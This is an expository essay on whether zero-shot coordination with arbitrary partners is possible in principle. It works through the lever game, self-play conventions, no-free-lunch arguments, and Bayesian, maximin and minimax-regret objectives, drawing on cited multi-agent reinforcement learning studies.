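# Whether zero-shot coordination with arbitrary partners is possible in principle

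## The question and the terms it needs

Zero-shot coordination is the task of working well with a partner at the first meeting, when the two have never trained together or agreed on anything beforehand. Two walkers who meet in a narrow passage face this task, as do two self-driving cars from different manufacturers at an unfamiliar junction. The name comes from machine learning research in 2020, but game theorists have studied how people coordinate without talking since Thomas Schelling's work around 1960. Most recent research is about how to build agents that do the task better. A more basic question is whether an agent could do it with any partner and, if not, what it has to assume about the partner.

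### The lever game

Two players each pull one of ten levers at the same moment, without talking. If both pull the same lever, they get 1 point for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used this game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* to show why coordinating with a stranger is hard. The levers have no labels that both players know, so the tenth stands out by its payoff and the other nine look alike.

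This is a coordination game because the players score by choosing compatible actions and have several ways to do so, here one for each lever. A policy, or strategy, is a rule that gives a player's next action for everything the player may have seen so far. With a single pull and nothing to see, a policy is a choice of lever or a set of probabilities over levers. The best response to a given partner policy is the policy that scores highest with it. If the partner always pulls lever 3, the best response is to pull lever 3, which scores 1 point. If the partner always pulls the tenth lever, the best response is to pull the tenth, which scores 0.9. If the partner picks one of the nine look-alikes at random, pulling any of those nine scores 1/9 on average, about 0.11, and pulling the tenth scores nothing.

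A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only because both sides follow it. "Always pull lever 3" and driving on the left are examples. Conventions are harmless, even necessary, inside a group that shares them. They cause problems when agents develop them in private, as happens with the most common way of training cooperative agents.

In self-play, an agent practises with copies of itself or with partners trained alongside it. If two agents start by pulling levers more or less at random, they may happen to match on lever 3 slightly more often than on the others. Lever 3 then earns slightly more, so both pull it more often, until they pull nothing else. They now earn 1 point every time, the most the game pays. A second pair, trained separately from a different random start, may settle on lever 7 and do equally well. No pair whose training finds the highest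 joint score will settle on the tenth lever, because it pays only 0.9.

If a player from one pair is matched with a player from the other, and each pair's lever is equally likely to be any of the nine, the two choose the same lever one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would have earned 0.9 for certain if both had chosen the tenth lever. Hu and colleagues trained self-play agents from thirty random starts. As expected, the agents earned the full point with their training partners but failed with agents from other runs.

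Testing agents from separate training runs together is called cross-play. For two players, the cross-play score is the average over the two possible mixed teams, one with the first player from run A and the second from run B, and the other with the runs swapped. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe the gap between average self-play and average cross-play scores as the usual sign that agents have come to rely on private conventions. They also note that "separate runs" nearly always means one program started from different random seeds, whereas real strangers would come from different programs. To test whether this matters, they built 22 variants of one training method, kept the 11 that played competently, and paired agents across them in a cooperative card game called Yokai. Scores averaged 4.89 between seeds of the same variant and 4.85 between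 variants, so in that game testing across seeds was a fair substitute for testing across variants. However, all the variants implemented the same method, so the result doesn't show how agents would do with partners trained by a different one.

Agents trained by self-play in separate runs usually coordinate poorly when paired with one another (cross-play), but this can be avoided. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Hanabi, a card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and the team scores at most 25. With ordinary settings, two-player teams averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play, and four-player teams averaged 24.59 and 0.31. When the researchers raised the entropy bonus, a training reward for keeping choices random, from 0.01 to 0.05, cross-play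 scores rose to 24.45 for two players and 24.10 for four. The larger bonus delays commitment, so accidental choices early in training do not become conventions.

This remedy does not work well in the lever game. While both players pull all ten levers about equally often, each of the nine look-alike levers earns about 0.10 on average and the tenth earns about 0.09, so training shifts the players towards the nine, even though they cannot agree on which of those to pull.

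### Games in which the players see different things

Most cooperative tasks last longer than one lever pull and show each participant a different part of the situation. Researchers model them as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes agents that act in parallel, each on its own local view, and receive one shared reward. At every step, the joint action changes the state of the world and each agent gets a new partial view of it. The lever game is the smallest case, with one step and nothing to observe.

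*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly bigger game. Alice sees an animal, either a cat or a dog, and Bob does not. Alice can signal to Bob by switching a light on or leaving it off, which doesn't change the score. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall, so that Bob sees the animal himself, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob then guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and gains half a point. "Light on means cat" is a convention worth 10 points, and so is "light on means dog", but an Alice with one convention and a Bob with the other lose 10 points every time. If strangers are equally likely to hold either convention, signalling earns 0 on average, while removing the wall always earns 5. Removing the wall is like choosing the tenth lever, because it earns less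 than a shared convention but doesn't require one.

In such games, a policy takes an agent's whole history of observations and actions and returns an action, or probabilities over actions. A policy fixed in advance can therefore still respond to the partner. For example, the rule "pull whatever lever my partner pulled last time" can produce different behaviour with different partners.

### Which partners count as arbitrary

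Taken literally, an arbitrary partner may follow any policy. It may always pull lever 4, pull at random, or avoid the lever the other player last chose. It need not be trying to earn the reward. With one pull against such a partner, a player in the lever game can guarantee an average payoff of at most about 0.099. To do this, the player pulls the tenth lever with probability 0.110 and each of the others with probability 0.099, so that every lever the partner might choose gives the same expected payoff.

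A milder reading admits only partners who are competent at the task. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) defines competence formally, given a pool of possible teammates and a minimum score. An agent in the pool is competent if it belongs to at least one team, drawn from the pool, whose expected score reaches the minimum. If the minimum in the lever game is 0.9, a player who always pulls lever 3 is competent as long as the pool contains another who does the same. A player who chooses among all ten levers at random is not competent, because no partner can expect to earn more than 0.1 with it. Restricting the pool to competent agents makes coordination easier, but it can still be hard because two competent agents may fail together. For example, a lever-3 player and a lever-5 player can both be competent, but they earn nothing as a pair.

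In ad hoc teamwork, an agent must perform well in a team of given, unfamiliar partners who may not be trying to adapt. They may be old software that nobody can rewrite. Stone and colleagues proposed a test that draws a team meeting a minimum score from a pool of agents, replaces a random member with the newcomer and records the team's score. The newcomer knows which agents are in the pool but not which are in the team. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to three assumptions: the agents have not coordinated beforehand, the newcomer does not control its teammates' policies, and all the agents share an objective.

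Zero-shot coordination, as Hu and colleagues define it, assumes that the partner is trying to solve the same problem. They imagine several designers who build agents separately, for games they do not know in advance, and ask what learning rule they should all adopt. The designers may agree on a general method but may not exchange policies. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the partners as other rational agents that work from the same minimal assumptions. An agent can then reason that its partner is also looking for a choice that a stranger could find.

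The lever game shows how the two settings differ. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an ad hoc agent trained against a population of self-play agents would spread its pulls over the nine identical levers, whereas a zero-shot agent pulls the tenth. The zero-shot agent earns 0.9 with another of its kind and nothing with the self-play agents, with whom the ad hoc agent earns 0.11. Suppose an agent is unsure which kind of partner it has, and the partner pulls the tenth lever with probability *p* and otherwise picks one of the nine at random. The tenth lever then earns 0.9*p* and any other earns (1 − *p*)/9, so the tenth is the better choice if *p* exceeds 1/9.1, or about 11 per cent.

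Researchers disagree about which assumption is more sensible. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) argues against requiring an agent to do well with any strong self-play policy, because few policies that score well in Hanabi self-play are also suited to coordinating with outsiders. On that view, when an agent fails with an unsuitable partner, the partner is at fault. The ad hoc side replies that whoever sends a robot to an earthquake site cannot choose how the other robots were programmed.

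Researchers also use the term "zero-shot coordination" inconsistently. Mirsky and colleagues define it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all teammates receive identical rewards, while *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022) places it outside ad hoc teamwork because it concerns a first attempt. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) does not allow zero-shot agents to change their policies when they meet a new partner, but *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) applies the term to agents that infer a partner's intent and adjust to it during play. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, apply it to agents that practise with a wide range of suboptimal partners and then play with people.

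Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because a fixed policy can include instructions for adjusting to its partner. Treutlein and colleagues note that the best zero-shot policies often do this, forming a convention within a single episode (one complete play of the game). According to Hayler and colleagues, adapting to the same partner over repeated episodes does fall outside the standard setting.

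### What counts as solving the problem

The strictest standard is success on the first move. Players can meet it in the lever game because the tenth lever pays differently from the other nine, so two players who each look for a choice that a stranger could find will both pull it. If all ten levers paid the same, they could do no better than chance. Hu and colleagues proposed a training method, other-play, that finds the tenth lever without anyone pointing it out.

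A looser standard allows for success after some learning. If the game lasts a hundred pulls and the partner always pulls lever 3, a newcomer who can see the partner's choices needs one pull to find this out and earns at least 99 points. When a partner's strategy is fixed, Stone and colleagues recommend learning it and playing the best response, but they warn that the analysis becomes intricate once the partner adapts too. For example, if Alice starts on lever 3 and Bob on lever 5, and each copies the other's last pull, they swap levers every round and never match.

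One can also require only that the agent do as well as anyone could have with its actual partner. Regret measures the shortfall, which is the best response's payoff with that partner minus the agent's. If the partner picks one of ten levers uniformly at random, the best response earns 0.1 on average. An agent that also earns 0.1 has no regret, even though the two fail to match 90% of the time. A hopeless partner therefore does not count against the agent, and this is the only one of these standards that an agent could conceivably meet with every partner.

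Whether zero-shot coordination with arbitrary partners is possible depends on which partners "arbitrary" includes and what counts as success. A proof for one combination of partners and success standard can leave another open. The cases below are ordered roughly from partners about whom the agent may assume nothing to partners who share its method of reasoning, its training culture or ordinary human conventions.

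## A partner who could be playing any strategy at all

One way to model an agent that assumes nothing about its partner is to have it treat every strategy the partner could follow as equally likely. The probabilities it gives to possible partners before observing anything are its prior, and here the prior is uniform. An agent with this prior cannot learn anything from watching its partner, and in a simple matching game all its policies earn the same on average.

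### Two levers and three rounds

Suppose two players play a three-round game with two identical levers. In each round, both pull a lever at the same moment and then see what the other pulled. They score 1 point if the levers match and nothing otherwise. A deterministic strategy for the partner is a table that names a lever for every possible history of both players' pulls. Before the first round there is one history, the empty one. Before the second there are 4, because each player has pulled one of two levers, and before the third there are 16. The table therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 entries with two options for each, so there are 2^21 = 2,097,152 possible deterministic partners.

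Giving every table equal probability is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each of the 21 entries. Half of the tables have lever 1 as the first-round entry. If the partner pulls lever 1, 1,048,576 tables remain. The second round uses a different entry, and half of the remaining tables have lever 1 there too. After the second round, 524,288 tables remain, again evenly split between the two levers for the third. No entry is used twice, because the history gets longer every round. Whatever the agent pulls, and however it uses its observations, it matches with probability one half in each round, so every policy averages 1.5 matches over three rounds.

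Deterministic policies tie on the full distribution of scores, not only on the average. Each one matches in all three rounds with exactly 262,144 of the tables, because three perfect rounds fix 3 entries and leave the other 18 free. It matches twice with 786,432 tables, once with another 786,432, and never with 262,144. These four totals are the same for every deterministic policy, from a carefully designed learner to a player who always pulls lever 1, though the partners that make up each total differ.

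Many of the tables differ only in entries that are never used. For example, a partner who opens with lever 1 never uses its entries for histories in which it opened with lever 2. Only 7 entries matter (one for the first round, two for the second and four for the third), so the partner has 128 distinct ways to behave. Each corresponds to 16,384 tables, so counting behaviours instead of tables gives the same result.

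The uniform prior gives the same probabilities of play as a partner who tosses a coin in every round. An agent with this prior therefore treats every partner as a coin-tosser. Even after seeing the partner pull lever 1 fifty times in a row, it would still assign probability one half to lever 1 in the next round.

### When the tie is exact

The policies tie only if each of the agent's actions has the same average payoff when all the partner's actions are equally likely. If *G*(*a*, *b*) is the payoff when the agent plays *a* and the partner plays *b*, and the partner has *n* actions, the sum of *G*(*a*, *b*) over all *b*, divided by *n*, must be the same number *c* for every *a*. Every policy then has an expected payoff of *c* per round. If the averages differ, the agent still learns nothing from observation, but the policies no longer tie, and the best one repeats the action with the highest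 average.

In the ten-lever game, every policy does almost equally well against a random partner. Each look-alike lever averages 0.1 points per round and the tenth averages 0.09, so any policy expects between 9 and 10 points over a hundred rounds. But this small difference leads two agents who both hold the uniform prior to avoid the tenth lever, the only one they could both have singled out.

In the game with the cat and the dog, the gaps are larger. If Bob is equally likely to guess "cat", guess "dog" or decline, his choice earns an average of (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.17 points, whatever he has seen. Alice expects 0.17 points from signalling with the light and −4.83 from removing the wall, which deducts 5 points. Her best policy is to end the game at once and take 1 point.

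Dilão and Graciano, in *Evaluating deterministic policies in two-player iterated games*, made a related calculation for games with two actions, in which one player follows a fixed rule and the other chooses each move with equal probability. Their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma pays each player 3 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 11 and a lone cooperator −9. Against the random opponent, cooperating averages −3 and defecting averages 3. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, cooperates half the time and averages 0, the same as choosing at random, because the opponent's last move does not predict the next one.

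### A partner with one fixed lever

Now suppose the partner picks one of the two levers with equal probability before the game and pulls it in every round. The agent matches half the time in the first round. It then knows the lever and matches in both remaining rounds, so it averages 2.5 matches out of 3.

To get this score, the agent pulls whatever lever its partner pulled last. The same rule still averages 1.5 across all 2,097,152 partners, so the extra match comes wholly from the assumption that the partner is steady. A different assumption makes the rule a bad one, as the expected matches over three rounds show:

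| Agent's rule after the first round | Any strategy equally likely | Partner never changes lever | Partner changes lever every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever the partner pulled last | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Pull the lever the partner did not pull last | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Always pull lever 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An agent can benefit from its assumption without being confident in it. Let *f* be the probability that the partner never changes lever and *s* the probability that it changes every round, with the remaining probability spread evenly over all strategies. Copying the partner's last lever then earns 1.5 + *f* − *s* matches on average. If *f* is 2 per cent and *s* is 1 per cent, copying is the better rule, but only by a hundredth of a match.

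The list of possible partners can also be much longer than two. Suppose the agent knows that its partner follows one of a list of deterministic strategies. In each round, it can pull the lever that most of the strategies still consistent with the history would pull. Each miss then rules out at least half of the remaining strategies, so with 1,000 strategies on the list, the agent misses at most nine times, however long the game lasts. With all 128 behaviours of the three-round game on the list, the bound is seven misses, which guarantees nothing because the game has only three rounds.

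### The theorems for search and prediction

The best-known result of this kind concerns search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered algorithms that look for, say, the lowest value of an unknown function on a finite set of points. Each algorithm examines one new point at a time and may use all its earlier findings to choose the next. They proved that, averaged over all possible functions, any two algorithms are equally likely to find any given sequence of values, so they do equally well on any measure that depends only on the values found. An algorithm that heads uphill is therefore as good, on average, at finding low values as one that heads downhill.

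The reasoning is the same as with the levers. When every function is equally likely, the values at visited points give no information about the rest. Wolpert and Macready have to exclude repeat visits by definition, whereas in a repeated game no history can occur twice, because it grows each round. However, a search algorithm scores by finding good values, while the lever player scores by guessing the next value correctly. All search algorithms therefore do equally well on a constant function, but a partner who always pulls the same lever is the easiest to match.

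The no-free-lunch theorem for prediction is a closer relative. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with someone who guesses each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are 8 possible sequences of tasty and not tasty, and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule is right on all three days in one sequence, on two days in three sequences, on one day in three sequences, and never in one. The proportions were the same with the levers. Oatmeal doesn't react to the guesses, while a partner may react to the agent's pulls, but this doesn't change the proportions when every way of reacting is equally likely.

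No published version of the theorem for partners or teammates seems to exist. The version above is a fresh derivation that needs only counting. Wolpert and Macready's *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, the nearest published extension to games, averages over payoff functions, not partners. It includes a case in which some training methods do better than others on average. Players train together to produce a champion, who then meets an opponent that makes the worst possible reply. Once a training method has found a reply that makes one move worse than another, fully tested move, it can stop exploring the worse move, and so it beats methods that keep exploring it. This happens because the champion's score depends on replies that nobody may have tried in training, whereas in the lever game only the pulls actually made count.

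### Whether such partners matter

The obvious objection is that nearly all of these partners are nonsense. In a game of a hundred rounds with two levers, a strategy has about 10^30 entries that could matter. That is far more than all the world's computers could store, so nobody could write down a typical strategy, or follow one except by tossing coins. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) includes a bound on how many strategies have shorter descriptions. If a string of bits is drawn at random, the probability that a program at least *k* bits shorter can produce it is at most 2^(1−*k*). So at most about one strategy in 500,000 can be described in even 20 fewer bits than it takes to list its entries. Strategies that a person could explain in a sentence are a tiny share of the total in any long game, so the theorem rules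 out little that anyone wants.

Critics of the no-free-lunch theorems for learning have raised a similar objection. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of someone who has seen a blue sky for a thousand years but, with a uniform prior, must think a green sky just as likely tomorrow. It proposes a prior that favours simple explanations instead. For search, Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely functions exactly when shuffling any function's values among the points always gives a function in the set. Very few sets meet this condition, and those that matter in practice are unlikely to.

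The objection succeeds against the uniform prior but does not supply a replacement. The payoffs of the lever game give no reason to expect a steady partner rather than one who switches every round. A preference for simple strategies doesn't favor either partner, because "never change lever" and "always change lever" are about equally simple. Wolpert and Macready accept that real problems do not come from a uniform distribution, but they reply that the existence of structure alone gives no reason to prefer any algorithm, and that a designer has to know what the structure is and build it in. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that algorithms tie again when averaged over all possible priors. In the lever game, every prior that makes steady partners more likely than switching ones has a mirror image that does the reverse, so knowing only that the partner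 isn't random does not tell the agent whether to copy it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. They argue that a uniform prior is also an assumption, which Wolpert has not justified. Statisticians and philosophers long ago stopped treating it as the neutral way to express ignorance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend the weaker claim, which needs no prior, that every learning rule fails in some situation where another succeeds. The same is true with partners. Any deterministic policy in the three-round game fails to match in every round against 262,144 of the partner's possible tables, while an agent that knew the table would match in all three. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) collects similar results for predicting endless sequences of two symbols, which is the task an agent faces when its partner ignores it and follows a preset sequence of levers.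 For any program that extrapolates such sequences, one can build another that handles all the same patterns and one more.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that a learning method should be judged relative to a model that its user supplies, and research on teamwork already works this way. The test proposed by Stone and colleagues takes the pool of possible teammates as an input. The pool may even be infinite, defined only by a limit on what teammates can do, such as a top speed of two metres per second. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types* (2019) deals with agents that start from a list of policies the other player might be using, such as repeating its opponent's last action, and discard those that don't fit what they see. Experimenters usually give every policy on the list the same probability, but the study found that these starting probabilities,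 and not only the choice of list, can significantly affect long-term performance.

Much current research builds the list of possible partners by simulation. Designers train a population of artificial partners. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, they then usually train a single agent to respond well to all of them, which tends to produce a generalist that does not adapt to individual partners. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) observe in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* that researchers often neglect the probabilities assigned to these partners, although an agent trained under one set of probabilities has a guarantee only for that set. Their method trains for the least favourable set.

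Assuming that partners are sensible does little to narrow the list of strategies they might play. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, define a class of sensible agents by two requirements. Each must learn to do nearly as well as the best response to its partner's observed behaviour, and any two members of the class must cooperate efficiently with each other. They show that any such class still meets both requirements if its members are changed to open with a secret code, an arbitrary sequence of actions, and to fall back on some other learning strategy if the partner does not play its part. With two levers and a code ten pulls long, a stranger has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the code. A stranger who guesses wrong must then cooperate with whatever learning strategy the partner falls back on, and Loftin and Oliehoek (2022),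 in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no method can do this reliably with every partner that adapts.

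## The lever game and a cooking game under three measures of success

An agent that considers every possible strategy equally likely learns nothing from watching its partner, so it has to work from a narrower set. Even if it knows which partners it might meet, it doesn't know which one it will get, so it still needs a way to weigh success with one partner against failure with another. Researchers mainly use three objectives for this, which lead to different choices even in the ten-lever game.

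### Three objectives, one pull

Let *U*(*π*, *σ*) be the average score of policy *π* with partner *σ*, and let *B*(*σ*) be the score of the best response to that partner. The regret is *R*(*π*, *σ*) = *B*(*σ*) − *U*(*π*, *σ*). The objectives are:

- Bayesian: choose *π* to maximise Σ *β*(*σ*) *U*(*π*, *σ*), the average score when partner *σ* has prior probability *β*(*σ*).
- Maximin: choose *π* to maximise min *U*(*π*, *σ*), the score with the worst partner in the set.
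- Minimax regret: choose *π* to minimise max *R*(*π*, *σ*), the largest regret with any partner in the set.

In the ten-lever game, suppose the partner always pulls the same lever, so there are ten possible partners. If the agent pulls a lever with probability *p*, it earns *p* on average with the partner who always pulls that lever, or 0.9*p* if it is the tenth lever.

A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior gets the same average payoffs as it would with a partner who pulls at random, so it can pick any of the nine levers that pay 1, or mix them. If it always pulls lever 3, it earns 1 point with one partner and nothing with the other nine.

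A maximin agent plays the same mixture here as it would with a partner who could follow any policy. It pulls each lever with probability inversely proportional to the lever's payoff, so its expected score is 9/91, or about 0.099, with each of the ten partners.

An agent that minimises its largest regret equalises its regrets instead. If it pulls each of the nine levers with probability *p* and the tenth with probability *q*, its regret is 1 − *p* with each partner who pulls one of the nine and 0.9(1 − *q*) with the partner who pulls the tenth. Setting these equal, with 9*p* + *q* = 1, gives *p* = 10/91 (about 0.110) and *q* = 1/91 (about 0.011). The regret is then 81/91, or about 0.890, with every partner. The agent rarely pulls the tenth lever because failing to match there gives a regret of only 0.9, whereas the maximin agent favours that lever because a match there gives a smaller reward.

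| Policy | Score with a partner on one of the nine | Score with a partner on the tenth | Average over all ten partners | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull lever 3 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 1 |
| Maximin mixture | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.901 |
| Minimax-regret mixture | 0.110 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.890 |
| Always pull the tenth | 0 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 1 |

Since the minimax-regret mixture has the same regret with each partner, its average regret is 0.890 under any prior. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026), which studies games between teams with unequal information, presents as the main attraction of minimax regret that its guarantee holds for every probability distribution over opponents. But a guarantee of losing at most 0.890 out of 1 isn't worth much. The regret is this large because the agent pulls only once, so it has no chance to learn its partner's lever.

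The result is different if the agent knows that its partner is also looking for a choice that a stranger could find. The set of possible partners then has one member, who pulls the tenth lever, and pulling it too is best under all three objectives, for 0.9 points and no regret. Two agents who both play the minimax-regret mixture earn only 0.109 on average when they meet, because the mixture protects each of them against partners who are stuck on one lever and makes no use of the fact that they reason alike.

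### A partner who spoils everything

If we add an eleventh partner who never pulls a lever, every policy has a worst score of 0, and maximin no longer gives the agent a reason to prefer one to another. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) met the same problem in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, with a single agent in an unknown environment. An imaginary adversary who may choose any prior over environments can choose one in which all rewards are zero, so they turned to regret. In the lever game, even the best response to the eleventh partner earns nothing, so regret with that partner is zero whatever the agent does. The largest regret is still 0.890 and the solution doesn't change.

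To keep maximin, Villin and colleagues suggest requiring that, for every partner in the set, at least two policies score differently. This excludes the absent partner but not a nearly hopeless one. Suppose the eleventh partner pulls lever 3 once in a hundred games and otherwise does nothing. To maximise its worst score, the maximin agent pulls lever 3 with probability 0.917. This guarantees it 0.009 points, but it also earns only 0.009 with each of the nine steady partners on other levers, where it could have earned 0.099. Regret with the nearly hopeless partner can never exceed 0.01, so this partner doesn't affect an agent that minimises its largest regret. Maximin makes more sense when falling below some score would be a disaster, as in Villin and colleagues' example of surgery.

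To compute regret, the agent's designers need to know the best response to every partner. In the lever game they can read it off the payoffs, but in a larger game they have to train a separate agent for each partner. Villin and colleagues did this in a cooking game, using 10 million steps of play per partner. For their ten training partners that comes to 100 million steps, compared with a limit of 40 million for training the policy itself. If an agent trained this way falls short of the true best response, the regret looks smaller than it is. Regret is also harder to measure when the partner adapts, because a different policy would have changed the partner's behaviour.

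### Choosing the worst mix of partners

Maximin can be recast as a contest in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary picks a prior over partners, neither seeing the other's choice. The contest has a value if neither side would gain by seeing the other's choice first. Villin and colleagues, adapting a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues, argue that it has one whenever the set of partners is finite. A game of limited length with finitely many observations and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, and any randomised policy is equivalent to a lottery over them. The average score is then Σ *φ*(*d*) *β*(*σ*) *U*(*d*, *σ*), where *φ*(*d*) is the probability of drawing deterministic policy *d*. This score is linear in the lottery for a fixed prior and linear in the prior for a fixed lottery, as the minimax theorem for zero-sum games requires.

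The same argument works for regret, as long as the agent is compared with the best response to its actual partner. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that it fails if the agent is compared with the best policy for the prior. In that case, an agent that sees the prior before choosing its policy has no regret, but one that chooses first does, unless a single policy is best for every prior.

The proof has a gap because Villin and colleagues also include teams made up of copies of the agent. If two copies each toss their own coin to choose between levers 1 and 2, they match half the time, but they would match every time if a single lottery picked one lever for both. With copies, the score is therefore no longer linear in the lottery's probabilities, so the argument holds only when the agent's partners are not copies of itself.

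In the lever game, the worst prior gives the tenth-lever partner a probability of 0.110 and each of the others 0.099. Every lever then earns the agent 0.099 on average, so "always pull lever 3" is a best response to the worst prior, even though its worst score is zero. Finding the worst prior and then training an agent against it is therefore not enough, so Villin and colleagues adjust the prior and the policy together. Their algorithm repeatedly raises the probability of partners with whom the current policy does badly and improves the policy against the resulting mix.

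They also consider real partners who are not in the training set. The distance between two partners is the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities, in the situation where that sum is largest. Suppose every real partner is within *ε* of some training partner, the game has *T* rounds, and every payoff is between −*r* and *r*. The worst score with real partners is then at most *εT*²*r*/2 lower than the worst score in training, and the largest regret is at most *εT*²*r* higher. They can guarantee no more for the average score than for the worst score, because all the real partners may be close to the hardest training partner.

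These bounds are loose. Two partners who always pull different levers are 2 apart, the greatest possible distance, so training with partners who pull nine of the levers guarantees nothing about playing with a partner who pulls the tenth. In a game of a hundred rounds with payoffs of at most 1, *ε* would have to be below 0.0002 for the bounds to guarantee a loss of less than one point.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the kitchen

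Villin and colleagues tested their method on a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where they could compute everything exactly. Each player gets 4 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The nine training partners included one who always cooperates, one who always defects, two versions of tit-for-tat and one who plays at random. The 512 test partners were random variations on these, each within a distance of 0.5. At that distance, the bound allows the worst score to drop by 11.25 points, and no score can be below 0, so the bound guaranteed nothing. In the test, however, the maximin policy's worst score did not drop at all.

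In the cooking game, two chefs share a kitchen and each earn 20 points for every tomato soup that either delivers. The same procedure, run with different random seeds, produced ten training partners and ten test partners. The partners varied in how much they valued the other player's reward and how strongly they disliked penalties. The table gives results with the unseen partners in both games.

| Training method | Dilemma: average | Dilemma: worst score | Dilemma: largest regret | Cooking: average | Cooking: worst score | Cooking: largest regret |
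|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Minimax regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Uniform prior over partners | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Self-play | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each objective achieved its intended result, but the maximin policy did so by learning to defect. Its guarantee is 3 points because that is the most anyone can earn with a partner who always defects, by defecting in all three rounds. Villin and colleagues report that the policy trained only with this partner, so it never learned how to respond to one who cooperates. Learning this would not have raised its guarantee, because an agent that defects while its partner cooperates already has 5 points and cannot finish below 3.

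Another policy could keep the same worst score and improve the average by responding better to partners who cooperate. Villin and colleagues think it could also reduce the largest regret, but it can't, because their set of partners includes a copy of the agent. Any policy that guarantees 3 points must defect for as long as its partner defects, so two copies of it defect throughout and get 3 points each. They could have had 12 each by cooperating, so the regret is 9.

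The cooking results are harder to interpret. Maximin training gave the highest average and the highest worst score. It also did best with a separate set of test partners from Melting Pot, an existing benchmark, averaging 273.8 against 171.8 for the uniform prior. But it also had the higher average with the training partners, 266.9 against 209.7, which is unexpected because training on the uniform prior directly maximises that average. In one kitchen, uniform training never got much above a score of zero with at least one partner. Villin and colleagues suggest that concentrating on difficult partners works as a curriculum and speeds up learning. If so, part of the maximin advantage comes from better training and would shrink if the other methods trained for longer. The maximin policy's worst score also fell from 225.3 with training partners to 66.0 with new ones, even though both groups came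 from the same procedure.

### Limiting what the adversary may do

The adversary in these experiments can only reweight a pool of ready-made partners. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) let the adversary create new ones. Their agent minimises its largest regret over all competent teammates, meaning those who can reach a minimum score when paired with their best response. Wang and colleagues don't expect this regret to reach zero. For example, two agents might have to pick up different objects when there are only two. If one possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second, every policy has some regret with at least one of them.

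Partners with whom no agent can score well produce little regret, but an adversary that maximises regret can still create bad partners. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a teammate has two actions. One earns the team 5 points whatever the agent does, so regret is zero. The other earns 1 or 0, depending on the agent. The adversary chooses the second action, even though it is worse for the team. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues add a bonus equal to the teammate's score with its best response, multiplied by a weight *λ*. They prove that the teammate reaches a required score *K* if *λ* is at least (*K* − *m*)/(*M* − *K*), where *M* is the highest score that any teammate can reach with its best response and *m* is the lowest score that any teammate can produce with the agent. In the lever game, with an agent that always pulls lever 3 and a required score of 0.9, the guarantee requires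 *λ* to be at least 9.

This still leaves a loophole. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. It performs perfectly with its best response, which keeps its distance, but causes high regret with an agent that has not learned to do so. ROTATE therefore rewards teammates for competence in every situation that comes up in training, including those they reach only with the agent. In a small game with an action that ends play and takes a point from both sides, teammates trained on regret alone were nearly certain to choose that action in more than a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never chose it.

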